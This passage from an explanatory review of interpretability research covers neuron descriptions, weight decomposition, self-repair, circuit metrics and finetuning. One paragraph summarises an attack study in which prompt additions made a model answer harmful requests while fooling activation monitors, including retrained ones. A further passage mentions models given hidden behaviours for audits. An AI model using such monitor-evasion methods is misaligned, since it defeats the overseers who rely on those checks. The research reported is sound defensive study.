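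Simulation is a harder test of a description, which must predict how strongly the neuron activates on each token. For strong activations, these predictions repaired 73% of the restorable damage from removing the neuron. If removing a neuron did 10 units of damage and at most 8 were restorable, the simulation would repair about 5.8. Success with one neuron doesn't guarantee success with thousands at once, because the errors might add up.

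In another test, new text written using the descriptions activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This is better evidence than the 95% figure is that the descriptions identify what activates a neuron, because a description that only summarised old examples would be unlikely to lead to such text.

### What a neuron writes

A description of what activates a neuron can be useless for explaining its effects, and vice versa. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) concentrates on the effects. A neuron can only add a positive or negative multiple of its fixed output vector to the residual stream, whatever activated it. The causes of its activation can be far more complicated, because they depend on everything the network has computed up to that point.

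One example is neuron 2,760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. It activates when the model has to name the password-cracking program John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel. Its inputs mix computer security with the New Testament, but its output adds "John" in both cases. Much earlier work relied on automated descriptions of when neurons activate, and such a description of this neuron doesn't mention John.

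Shone and Dunlap, both at Anthropic, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is compatible with the older finding that many neurons respond to unrelated texts, because a neuron that writes "John" in response to unrelated texts still contributes only one concept. The figure depends on which cases they sampled and on the J-lens, the tool they used to interpret the output vectors.

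Researchers moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of them. One label can therefore describe an output wherever it appears, which makes explanations much shorter. Explanations of how a model recalls facts were still long, because making it get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons. Most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact, so a person could read the explanation despite its length.

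Knowing that a neuron's output promotes "John" helps explain why the model produced "John", but doesn't help predict which new prompts will activate the neuron. The practical results in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) fit this difference. Steering models with neurons, which requires only the neurons' output vectors, worked about as well as steering with trained methods. Detecting harmful text with neurons, which depends on what makes them fire, worked better than keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

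### Bigger models and stranger texts

The 92.2% result comes from one model and may not carry over to others. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a group posting on the forum LessWrong as inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed on each token to keep the rise in loss within the same 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed on each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

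This means that an explanation of a whole prediction in terms of neurons gets longer as models grow, even if every neuron in it is perfectly clear. The result doesn't show that the neurons mix unrelated concepts. Part of the increase may come from the test, since larger models have lower losses, which makes an allowance of 2.9% of the loss smaller in absolute terms.

inneratom-ai also question the count for Goodfire's model. It has a shared expert that runs on every token, and Tigges and colleagues left that expert intact. Once it is included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under their rule, not 7.8%. If one ranks all the active neurons together, 12% are enough.

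Routing may also partly explain why the neurons look clean. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked unusually selective only on the tokens that the router had sent to them. When the group sorted the same tokens with a simple clustering algorithm instead, the neurons looked almost as selective. A label such as "Colorado" might therefore be incomplete, because the full condition would be that the text mentions Colorado and the router has picked this expert. The group hasn't tried this on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token it is.

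Another LessWrong user, testingthewaters (2026), objects in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that the results depend on the texts used. The post suggests testing random gibberish, system prompts, jailbreaks, tokens known to make models behave strangely, and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. It also proposes judging an explanation by whether it helps us predict the model's behaviour more than reading the prompt does. These unusual texts matter more for safety than average ones. Until someone runs the tests, the 95% figure supports a causal generalisation only about familiar kinds of text.

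### What learned features still do better

According to *NeuronScope* (2026), one description per neuron is often too vague because many neurons are active on several distinct and often unrelated patterns. Tigges and colleagues' modes partly address this problem by allowing a neuron more than one role. But each role makes the description longer, and a dictionary of learned features can give each pattern its own entry.

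*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) compares neurons with learned features. Across 13 open transcoders, a substantial fraction of the features active in late layers each matched a single neuron, both in what they respond to and in what they write, with a cosine similarity above 0.7. Gerasimov and colleagues used about the same lenient threshold to match dictionary entries between runs.

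Transcoders reconstructed the blocks' output more accurately and were better at recovering fine-grained concepts, but pruned neurons (the original blocks with their weak activations removed) made a more faithful replacement for the model. Both results can hold because a transcoder can come close to a block's output on average while its remaining error falls in directions that later layers are sensitive to. Researchers therefore have reason to prefer transcoders for telling apart many similar concepts and pruned neurons for predicting what the model will do after an intervention.

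The case for learned features is strongest where a network has no neurons. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects models to pack many overlapping directions into the residual stream but not into the neurons of the feed-forward blocks, because compression is much more necessary in the stream and overlap everywhere would create too much interference. If this is right, Cammarata can be right about neurons even though directions in the stream overlap. A researcher who wants to know what an attention head copied from "Dallas" has no neuron to examine and needs some method of finding directions.

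### Dividing the weights

Neurons and learned features both describe a network's activations. Bushnaq and colleagues divide up the weights instead, because the weights do the computing. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition, writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces plus a small remainder:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each piece of a weight matrix, called a subcomponent, outputs a vector u scaled by how far the incoming activation points along another vector, v. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, and one subcomponent can span many neurons or several attention heads.

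A matrix can be written as such a sum in infinitely many ways, so the training must favour some of them. A second network predicts how important each piece is for the output on a given token, and the method rewards decompositions that need few pieces at a time. To check the predictions, it turns down the pieces marked as unimportant, fully or partly and in various combinations, and requires the output to stay roughly the same.

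Removing all the supposedly unimportant pieces together is too easy a test, because their effects can cancel out. Suppose one piece adds 5 to the score of "Austin" and another subtracts 5. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, but removing only one shifts it, so both are part of what the network is doing. Checking every combination would take far too long, so the method tests some at random. It is adversarial because it also searches for the combinations that do the most damage.

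The same requirement discourages feature splitting. If the method replaced one general piece with ten narrow copies, each marked as important only in its own context, the combined output would be far too large when the test turned the other nine back on. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available pieces from half to four times the original number, the number in use stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000. The transcoders they trained for comparison used more features when more were available.

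The decomposed model has four layers and 67 million parameters. The main decomposition used about 10,000 of the 38,912 available pieces, and an average token position needed only 205. With the same number of active units, the decomposition raised the loss less than transcoders trained in the usual way did. This advantage disappeared when the researchers trained all the methods on the same objectives, although the decomposition did better on objectives it hadn't been trained on.

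Studying weights also lets researchers analyze attention, which neurons leave out entirely. In the layer that Bushnaq and colleagues studied most closely, the pieces of the weights usually spread across several heads, and several heads shared the job of attending to the previous token. An explanation that assigned this job to one head would have left out the others. The researchers also used their understanding of the pieces to edit by hand how the model predicts emoticons.

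The pieces don't capture everything, since the loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94 when only the important ones were left on. A short search for damaging combinations did limited harm, but after 160 steps the model's predictions had little to do with the original ones. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete resistance to such searches wouldn't be desirable, though they don't claim to know how much is enough. Some pieces in their decompositions also seemed to have two unrelated functions, depending on the sign of the input, so dividing the weights can evidently produce polysemantic parts too.

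### Strong connections that do no work

An explanation of a neural network needs both good units and a description of how they are connected. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) explain in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that this is why Anthropic began to draw attribution graphs for single prompts. Reading the connections directly from the weights would describe the model on every prompt, but many of those connections may be accidental.

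Units can be connected by accident because they share the residual stream. If one unit writes along a vector d and another responds to a vector e, the strength of their connection is d·e. Thousands of units share a stream of a few hundred dimensions, so most pairs of vectors overlap at least slightly. Two units can therefore have a strong connection that never helped reduce the training loss.

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (August 2026), Turner, Wu and Batson found such connections in a one-layer transformer from Anthropic. The model can complete the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", in which the last piece, "E", follows "IN". Yet the strongest direct connection from "IN" leads to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Other paths through the model outweigh this connection. A researcher who read the largest weights as the model's knowledge of spelling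 would have ranked "utions" as the most likely piece to follow "IN".

Turner and colleagues measured each connection's effectiveness (how much the model's predictions change without it) and its helpfulness (how much worse they get without it). The most effective connections were overwhelmingly helpful, while those in the middle range were a mix of helpful and harmful. Removing the least effective 70% raised the total loss of about 3.3 by only about 0.01.

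Writing out every connection between tokens, positions, transcoder features and outputs expanded the model's 2.9 million parameters to about 331 million, so the remaining 30% is still roughly 100 million connections. Even 2% would be about twice the number of parameters in the original model. Turner and colleagues suspect they were using the wrong units, and that the same model might look much sparser in others. For instance, one connection between "tokens that end words" and "tokens that begin words" could replace a vast number of connections between individual tokens.

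### How much is there to describe?

The number of units a model uses on a token roughly indicates how long a full explanation would be. The last column of this table gives the number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify those units, if every set of the same size were equally likely.

| Model and unit | Units available | Used per token | Rise in loss | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest Gemma 3, neurons | 37,000 | 14,000 | 2.9% | 35,000 |
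| Largest Gemma 3, neurons | 1.3 million | 286,000 | 2.9% | 1 million |
| 67-million-parameter model, pieces of weights | 10,000 | 205 | 8.5% | 1,400 |

The pieces of weights look far more economical, and they also cover attention. But they come from a much smaller model, and their figures in the table are for almost three times the rise in loss. Nobody has yet decomposed the weights of a model the size of the largest Gemma, so we don't know how the number of pieces would grow. The counts for neurons are probably too high, because related neurons tend to be active together, so knowing about some helps to predict the rest.

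Listing the units doesn't describe them, either. Under Franklin-Hall's rule, the label "Texas" counts for as much as the condition it stands for, whether it belongs to a neuron, a feature or a piece of the weights. Neurons have one advantage over learned features, which is that anyone with the model already has them. A learned feature comes with a second network that approximates the first, and the explanation has to account for the second network's errors.

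For a single behaviour, the totals matter much less. Arora and colleagues needed only about a hundred neurons to control subject–verb agreement, so an explanation of agreement can leave out the thousands of others that were active. The choice of unit also depends on where in the network the behaviour happens. Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, forecasts in The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico* that no single tool will be best for every part of the network. He regards feed-forward blocks as fairly sparse and tractable already. He expects researchers to use parameter decomposition for attention and, for the residual stream, some method that finds small subspaces.

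An explanation that mixed these units would have to connect them through the residual stream. Turner and colleagues expect pieces of weights to show the same sort of interference as features, so a large connection between two well-chosen units could still be interference, as in the "utions" example.

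## When do short explanations fail because a system's organisation is not stable?

Well-chosen units don't guarantee a short explanation. A short explanation leaves out most details, so it works only if those details make little difference to the result. They make little difference in robust processes, such as the firing of a neuron in Franklin-Hall's example.

Where nothing is robust, the ratio of added stability to cost can favour the long explanation. Suppose, as before, that an event occurs in 300 of 1,000 nearby variations on what happened, but that the packages now perform like this:

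| Package | Cost | Variations in which the event occurs | Stability boost | Boost ÷ cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 5 | 320 | 20 | 4 |
| Long | 50 | 950 | 650 | 13 |

The short package adds so little that the long one explains more than three times as much relative to its length. Similarly, explaining why a combination lock opened requires the whole code. "The first digit was 7" explains very little, because 999 of the 1,000 four-digit codes that begin with 7 would have failed.

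The lock has the same code every day. If the code changed after each opening, the whole code would explain only one opening. So a short explanation can fail because too many details matter or because the details that matter keep changing, and both happen in neural networks.

### What makes a system easy to divide?

In a 1962 essay, *The Architecture of Complexity*, Herbert Simon called a system nearly decomposable if its parts interact strongly within groups and only weakly between them. His example was a building with well-insulated rooms, each divided into cubicles by thin partitions. If the temperatures start out uneven, the cubicles within a room soon become equally warm, but the rooms take much longer to reach the same temperature as each other. We can therefore ignore the other rooms when predicting a cubicle's temperature over the next few minutes, but to predict it over the next day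 we need each room's average temperature, though not the temperature of every cubicle.

In *Discovering Complexity* (1993), William Bechtel and Robert Richardson described how biologists often begin by assuming that a system divides into parts with separate jobs. This assumption fails in some systems because what each part does depends heavily on what the others are doing. Stein's objection to mechanistic explanations of neural networks concerns such systems.

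One way to check is to remove two parts separately and then together:

interaction = effect of removing both − (effect of removing A + effect of removing B)

The interaction is zero if A and B contribute independently. Suppose either part can produce the answer alone, and removing both lowers the score by 10. Removing only one has no effect, so the interaction is 10. GPT-2's later feed-forward blocks are somewhat like this in the indirect object task, since the model can still do the task after losing any one of them, but not after losing all of them.

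In 2010, Stuart Glennan used the term "ephemeral mechanisms" for cases in which parts come together by chance, produce an event and don't stay in that arrangement. For example, a parcel might fall off a shelf and startle a dog, which knocks over a lamp. Each step follows a reliable generalisation, such as "loud noises startle dogs", but nobody would expect the whole sequence to happen again. The explanation of why the lamp fell is short and correct, but it applies only to that one event.

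An attribution graph for a single prompt could describe an organisation that is not stable. The weights are fixed, so the same prompt will produce the same activations each time. But the features in the graph may work together only on that prompt, and researchers have to try similar prompts to find out.

### When removing a part changes very little

Wang and colleagues found heads in GPT-2 that take over when the usual name movers are missing. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) looked for the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Chinchilla. They gave it 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport an athlete played, and measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the score of the most likely next token. The total effect is how much that score changes when researchers replace the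 layer's output with its output on another prompt and let every later layer respond.

Removing a layer should also harm any later layers that depend on it, so one would expect the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect. For most prompts and layers, it was smaller. In the examples shown, a later attention layer added more to the score of the most likely token after an earlier one was removed, which is called the Hydra effect. Some late feed-forward layers that had been lowering that score also lowered it less after the removal.

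These responses were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the drop in the token's score. If a middle layer had added 2 to the score, removing it would typically lower the score by about 0.6.

A researcher who saw only the drop of 0.6 couldn't tell what the layer had been doing. Three possibilities, again with invented numbers, are:

| Situation | What the layer added | What later layers added, before → after removal | Drop in the score |
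|---|---|---|---|
| The layer does little | 0.6 | 0 → 0 | 0.6 |
| A backup takes over | 2 | 0 → 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Later layers were cancelling it | 2 | −1.4 → 0 | 0.6 |

If a backup takes over when the layer is removed, it would be wrong to conclude that the layer did little, because it was producing most of the score in the intact model. Cancellation is less clear. The removal test gives a reasonable estimate of the layer's net contribution, 0.6, but is misleading about how much the layer wrote, which was a lot.

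Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied single attention heads in several families of models, using ordinary text instead of a narrow set of prompts. They define self-repair as

self-repair = change in the correct token's score − change in the head's direct effect

Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the score, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2. The self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. For many heads in later layers, removal led to some self-repair, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's contribution, so removing the head raised the score.

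Part of the repair involves no backup. Before a transformer computes its final scores, it divides the residual stream by a measure of the stream's size. This is the layer normalisation that most analyses treat as a technicality. Removing a head that agrees with the rest of the stream makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and every remaining contribution grows. Suppose the correct token's score is 15 and the remaining contributions grow by 2%. Removing a head that had added 0.5 changes the score by

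0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21

More than half of the loss has disappeared, although no other component has changed its output. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as only a rough guide. Setting a head's output to zero can make the problem worse, because it can greatly change the size of the stream. They suggest avoiding zeroing, or holding the normalisation fixed during the test.

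On any one token, a few neurons often repaired much of the damage. In Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most restored at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined. But the neurons changed with the text. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked in the top ten for compensation on more than 16% of tokens. An explanation that named these neurons would be short for any one token but would have to name different neurons for most others.

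It is unclear why training would produce backups for damage that never happens in normal use. Wang and colleagues suspected dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, but McGrath and colleagues' model had been trained without it, so dropout can't be the whole explanation. Rushing and Nanda discuss the possibility that the stream holds a draft answer that each layer improves. If so, when a head fails to copy a name, the signal that a name is needed stays in the stream, and a later head can respond to it. In support of this, they report that GPT-2's backup heads also copy names in ordinary text when no head has been disabled. But the heads that copy information from the previous token, and those that continue repeated patterns, don't seem to have backups, so the idea may apply only to some functions.

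### Robust answers and dispensable parts

Self-repair makes a network's answer more stable, but each part then explains the answer less well. Suppose a model names the right person in 900 of 1,000 variations on its internal state. Citing one particular head raises this to 910, while citing the earlier signal that both the head and its backup respond to raises it to 990. If each explanation has a length of 5, the gain per unit of length is 2 for the head and 18 for the signal. A short explanation is still possible if it cites the signal instead of the head.

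Franklin-Hall's reply to the objection about backup causes works well here because one description, "some head copies the name that wasn't repeated", can cover both the head and its backup. But this requires evidence that the backup does the same job in the same way. If the backup produces the answer differently, the abstract description must either list the alternatives or leave out how the network produced the answer.

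Biologists have faced similar difficulties, and Hu and colleagues describe an example in zebra finches. When researchers briefly silence a certain region of the bird's brain, its singing immediately gets worse, but it recovers when they destroy the same region permanently. Brief silencing exaggerates how much the song depends on the region because it also disrupts other regions. In a language model, disabling a part often understates its importance, because later layers compensate within the same run.

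The other example is a study of mice that had to wait before making a movement. Neural activity on both sides of the brain predicted the movement. When the researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity quickly recovered, but when they silenced both, activity didn't recover before the wait ended. The two sides apparently formed partly redundant modules, each able to restore the other. This is the same test as removing A, B and then both, and the natural way to check for backups in a network.

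Self-repair is less of a problem for finding circuits than for measuring what each part contributes. Rushing and Nanda point out that a few parts matter far more than the rest, so they usually still stand out after a partial repair. A search is less reliable for parts near the cutoff. Repair also varies between parts, so a search may leave out a part that has a good backup and include one that contributes less but has no backup.

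### Does the circuit change, or only the test?

In Wang and colleagues' original test, the indirect object circuit kept 87% of the gap between the two names' scores. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested the same circuit in other ways and got percentages from below 0% to above 100%. A negative percentage means that the circuit gave the wrong name the higher score.

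The scores rose substantially when the researchers cut the connections outside the circuit instead of replacing whole components. The scores fell when the replacement values came from a single other sentence instead of an average over many, and also when the researchers replaced values at every token position. Wang and colleagues had described the circuit in terms of connections at particular positions. The test that best fits that description gave a typical score well over 100%, which means the isolated circuit separated the two names more strongly than the full model did.

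Even the order in which we average and divide changes the percentage. Suppose the full model's gaps on two sentences are 4 and 1, while the circuit's gaps are 2 and 2. If we average the gaps first, the circuit keeps 2 ÷ 2.5, or 80%. If we calculate a percentage for each sentence first, we get 50% and 200%, which average to 125%.

The researchers changed the job they were asking the circuit to do, but GPT-2's weights and the sentences stayed the same, so none of this shows that GPT-2's organisation is unstable. Miller and colleagues demonstrate the effect of such a change with a tiny transformer whose program they know exactly, because it was compiled into the weights instead of learned through training. At each position, the transformer has to output the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only information about position, which is the same for every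 input of a given length. Replacing the connection's value with one from another input of that length therefore changes nothing, and the connection doesn't seem to belong to the circuit. Setting the value to zero destroys the information, which makes the connection seem essential. Three automated search methods recovered the correct circuit perfectly once the researchers used the same kind of replacement to define "correct" and to run the search.

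Researchers face the same choice with language models. If they replace values with zeros, they test whether a circuit includes whatever makes the model produce a name at all. If they instead use averages from similar sentences, that part keeps working, and they test only how the model chooses between names. Two researchers could therefore report different circuits and both be right, because they tested different things.

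The differences between individual sentences are harder to dismiss, because the scores varied widely even with the method held fixed. The middle half of the scores covered a range of up to 50 percentage points, and some scores reached tens of thousands of percent. Those extremes may come from sentences on which the full model barely preferred either name, since dividing an ordinary gap of 2 for the circuit by a gap of 0.01 for the full model gives 20,000%. Such tiny gaps can't explain the wide spread in the middle half. The circuit also did consistently better when the repeated name came first in the sentence than when it came second.

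So the circuit describes GPT-2's average behaviour well, but not its behaviour on many individual sentences. GPT-2 may use somewhat different parts on different sentences, or the circuit may be missing parts that matter more on some of them. The scores alone don't distinguish these two explanations. Circuits for other tasks also often fail to transfer fully from one version of the task to another, so the problem probably isn't limited to this task.

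### Arithmetic by many small rules

Sometimes a network's organisation is stable, but nobody can describe it briefly. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four language models, including Llama 3 8B, complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They wanted to know whether the models had memorised the answers or had learned a procedure that works for numbers of any size, like the one people learn at school. They concluded that the models had done neither.

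When Llama 3 8B does arithmetic, a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the last position. From about halfway through the network, neurons in the feed-forward blocks raise the scores of possible answers at that position. Each important neuron follows a simple rule, or heuristic. For example, one is active on subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond to properties such as whether the first number is even.

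Several rules together can give an answer that no single rule gives. Suppose a model is computing 226 − 68. One neuron promotes every answer from 150 to 180, another promotes answers from 130 to 165, and a third promotes answers ending in 8. The only answer that all three promote is 158, which is correct.

The model needs about 200 neurons in each of 16 layers for one operation, or 3,200 in total. Roughly 45% of the neurons important for each operation are important only for that one. An automated procedure matched 91% of them to at least one type of rule that the researchers had defined, such as a range of answers. The researchers could not clearly identify a pattern in the remaining neurons.

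The rules overlap, so the model can still answer most sums correctly after losing one type. Nikankin and colleagues removed all the neurons for one type of rule and tested the model on sums where that rule applied. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95% to 66%. It fell less on sums where the rule didn't apply, as expected if the neurons implement that rule.

The short causal generalisation "the model gives the correct difference" predicts most of the answers but does not help predict the mistakes. The researchers compared 50 problems the model got right with 50 it got wrong. They had expected the wrong ones to involve too few rules, but those problems had more matching neurons on average. Together, however, these neurons added slightly less to the score of the correct answer. To predict an error, someone would need to know how strongly each of many neurons responds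 to the particular numbers in the problem.

A description of the rules Pythia-6.9B uses for arithmetic is long, but most of it stays true for much of training. Nikankin and colleagues found that the model built up these rules gradually. Their analysis began at step 23,000, the earliest saved version that was good at arithmetic. From there to the end of training at step 143,000, the neurons that kept their rule until the end provided an average of 79% of what all the rules contributed at each stage.

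The result may depend on how these models split numbers into tokens. Llama 3 treats every number up to 1,000 as a single token, which makes a digit-by-digit method hard to use, and Nikankin and colleagues say that models with one token per digit might behave differently. The models also had to answer immediately. A model that writes out its working can follow a procedure in the written steps even if none of its layers follows one internally, and those steps might then provide a short explanation.

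### The same algorithm in different parts

Hu and colleagues cite two studies from 2024 as evidence that algorithms can stay fairly constant while the components that carry them out change. In one, Curt Tigges and others followed Pythia models of several sizes through training and found that different attention heads took over some of the roles, but the overall algorithm remained. In the other, Jack Merullo and others found that a larger version of GPT-2 uses much of the indirect object circuit for a different task, naming the colour of an object.

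Individual neurons carry over much less well between models. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* compared every pair of neurons across five GPT-2 models with different random starting values. Over 100 million tokens, it found that only 1% to 5% of neurons were universal, meaning that they had close counterparts in the other models. A claim such as "neuron 2,760 does this" therefore almost never applies to another model, even one with the same design. The models may still work in the same way, because several neurons in one model might together do what a single neuron does in another.

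If a network's algorithm is stable but the parts that carry it out are not, an explanation can cite roles. "An early head copies information about each word to the next position" can be true of two models, or of one model at two stages of training, even if a different head does this each time. This description is shorter than a separate list of heads for each model. But under Franklin-Hall's rule about labels, researchers still have to specify what "an early head" refers to in each case. Citing roles therefore shortens an explanation most when researchers have an easy and reliable way to find the parts that fill them.

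Something similar happens in brains, where neuroscientists call it representational drift. Schoonover and others (2021) recorded neurons in the part of a mouse's brain that responds to smells and found that the responses changed over days and weeks. A classifier that could identify smells from the neurons' activity on the first day was close to chance after about a month. In other experiments, mice kept performing a familiar task well while the neurons active during it gradually changed.

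A language model with fixed weights doesn't drift in this way, because the same input always gives the same activations. The comparison applies to models that developers continue to train. A probe or neuron label that was accurate for one version might be wrong for the next, even if the model's behaviour hasn't changed. Most of the available evidence on how often this happens concerns fairly small amounts of extra training.

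### What changes when developers finetune a model?

Finetuning trains a finished model further, usually on a narrower set of examples. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in several finetuned models with the same neuron in the original. They conclude that finetuning reuses functions the neurons acquired during pretraining. Researchers had deliberately given some of the finetuned models hidden behaviours, and the comparison helped an auditor find them.

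*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Mechanisms in Base Models* reports a similar result for backtracking, in which a model abandons a line of reasoning and tries another. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B backtracks because it was finetuned on reasoning, but the behaviour depends partly on a direction already present in the original Llama model. Adding that direction to the finetuned model's activations makes it backtrack.

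Reuse makes a short explanation possible because researchers can describe only what changed. Sometimes the change is also easy to find. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared models' activations before and after finetuning on a narrow subject, using the first few tokens of random, unrelated text. Adding the difference to the model's activations made the model write text that resembled the finetuning data in format and general content.

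But a reused part can acquire a new effect. A direction that helps cause backtracking in the finetuned model may have had some other role in the original, so researchers can't assume that a label from the original still covers everything the part does. Narrow finetuning is also the easy case, and we can't infer from these experiments how much of a model's organisation would survive long training on many tasks at once.

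Shone and Dunlap's experiments on unlearning show that a model's behaviour can also change more than its internal organisation. Unlearning methods train a model to lose dangerous knowledge, in this case about hacking. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. If so, "the model gets hacking questions wrong" would be true of the finetuned model, but a small change that exposed the knowledge again could make it false. Someone who knew that the facts were still stored would be better prepared for that reversal.

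### Which descriptions survive?

In a mixture-of-experts model, the parts in use can change from one token to the next. If the router scores two similar experts 0.51 and 0.49 for the last available slot, a small change in the prompt could replace one with the other. An explanation that named a neuron in the first expert would then fail, even if the second expert did the same job. However, experts that the router doesn't select contribute nothing on that token, so an explanation of that token can ignore them.

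Routing is therefore a problem for short explanations only if similar prompts often go to different experts and those experts work differently. The experiments on self-repair, arithmetic and the indirect object circuit don't test whether this happens, because they all used models without experts. If the experts are interchangeable, an explanation can cite the role they share, but otherwise it has to include the router's decision.

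In other cases the algorithm varies while the relation between inputs and outputs stays the same. For example, the Clock network and the Pizza network both output the sum of their inputs modulo 59. One can explain this by describing each algorithm separately, or by pointing out that training continued until both networks got the sums right. The second explanation is much shorter, and is the kind Lillicrap and Kording prefer, but it won't predict what happens when someone damages one of the networks.

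Someone can also deliberately exploit the gap between behaviour and internal state. Bailey and others (2024) searched for additions to a prompt that would make a language model comply with harmful requests while keeping its activations looking harmless to a monitor. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time, and the monitors missed nearly all of them. They then repeatedly retrained a monitor on the attacks and searched again, and got past it in more than 70 rounds. The claim "harmful answers come with this pattern of activation" may hold well for ordinary prompts, but it isn't stable when someone is looking for exceptions. The monitor's designers would have to state that limit or find a pattern that is always present when the model gives a harmful answer.

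AI agents are the hardest case, because they can save notes and use tools that other people change. Suppose an agent refuses to delete a folder on Monday but deletes it on Friday in response to the same request. In between, it saved a note that the folder is out of date, and someone gave it access to a backup system. The model's weights are the same, but the rule "it refuses to delete folders" is no longer true.

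We can recover a stable rule by counting the notes and tools as part of the input. For example, the agent might reliably delete a folder whenever a backup exists and a note lists the folder as out of date. Simon's example of a building suggests that this will work when the parts of a system change at very different speeds. An agent's activations change within a fraction of a second, its notes over hours or days, and its weights only when someone trains it again. To explain one decision, we can treat the notes and weights as fixed. Over a longer period, we have to include how the notes change, and the explanation stays short only if a summary of them is enough, as the average temperature is for a room.

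If any of a thousand notes could affect the agent's decision, and the notes change every day, there may be no stable rule short enough to be useful. A researcher can still explain a single event, as with Glennan's ephemeral mechanisms. They could restore the agent's state from Friday, delete the note about the folder and run the agent again several times. If it now usually refuses, the note made a difference. This can be a short, well-tested explanation of what happened on Friday, though it may not help much to predict what the agent will do the following week.

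It is unclear how common such cases are. The experiments on self-repair and circuits used fixed, usually short texts, so they don't measure how much the causes of an agent's behaviour shift as its memory grows. Rerunning an event requires a complete record, including the notes, the results from each tool and the exact version of the model. Without this record, researchers can't check even an explanation of that one event.

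## How should a claim about a network's internals be worded?

Suppose researchers train a simple classifier on the activations in layer 12 of a language model, and it distinguishes positive text from negative with 92% accuracy. This result would justify writing that a classifier can predict sentiment from layer 12, but not that the model represents sentiment there, because the model may never use the information the classifier found.

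Joshi and colleagues use this example to argue that researchers should word claims to match the kind of evidence they have. They borrow a scheme from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who sorted causal questions into three kinds, arranged as the rungs of a ladder.

| Rung | Question about sentiment | What a researcher does |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Do the activations differ between positive and negative reviews? | Records activations and trains a classifier on them |
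| Intervention | Does changing the activations change the model's verdicts, on average? | Overwrites or shifts the activations and reruns the model |
| Counterfactual | The model called this review positive. Would it have called it negative if its sentiment feature had been low? | Reruns this one case with the feature changed and everything else held fixed |

Evidence from one rung doesn't settle a question on a higher one. Suppose an internal value h is high on reviews full of exclamation marks, and the model calls 80% of those reviews negative. A researcher then sets h high on a mixed batch of reviews, and the model still calls only half of them negative, as it did before. In Pearl's notation,

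p(negative | h is high) = 0.8, but p(negative | do(h is high)) = 0.5

where "do" means that someone set the value instead of waiting for it to occur. In this case h goes along with negative verdicts but doesn't produce them.

Joshi and colleagues say that activation patching supports claims about interventions but not counterfactuals, because a counterfactual also requires a model of what stays fixed. This seems too strict for claims about raw activations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) treats a network and its inputs as a complete causal model, and anyone with the weights can rerun the same prompt with one activation changed. Joshi and colleagues' objection is stronger for claims about sentiment, because if the model had represented the review as negative, many other activations would presumably have differed too, and a single patch doesn't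 show which.

### Saying what the experiment measured

Joshi and colleagues ask researchers to state three things. One is the estimand, the quantity that would answer the question if they could compute it exactly. For a sentiment feature s, it might be

effect = average of [p(positive | do(s = s₋)) − p(positive)]

over English film reviews, where s₋ is the feature's value on a typical negative review. If the average probability of a positive verdict falls from 0.70 to 0.30, the estimated effect is −0.40. The classifier's accuracy is an estimate of something else, namely how well one can decode sentiment.

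Researchers should also state the intervention class, meaning the changes the claim covers. Setting the feature to values it takes on real reviews is one class, and adding ten times the feature's direction is another. A result about one may not hold for the other.

Finally, the researchers should describe the equivalence class, the set of explanations they can't distinguish using the evidence they have. Suppose all the positive reviews in the experiment were of comedies and all the negative ones were of horror films. "The feature tracks sentiment" and "the feature tracks genre" would then belong to the same class, because they predict the same results. The researchers can report the effect of −0.40 with confidence, since it is the same under either explanation, but they don't have enough evidence to say that the feature tracks sentiment. They could distinguish the two explanations by testing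 a few positive reviews of horror films.

How far to narrow the class depends on the intended use. Joshi and colleagues suggest that steering may only require finding the right subspace, while editing a piece of knowledge requires finding the individual elements within that subspace.

### Errors between a result and a mechanism

Hu and colleagues draw on the history of neuroscience to address the same problem. They set out six principles, each meant to prevent a particular mistake.

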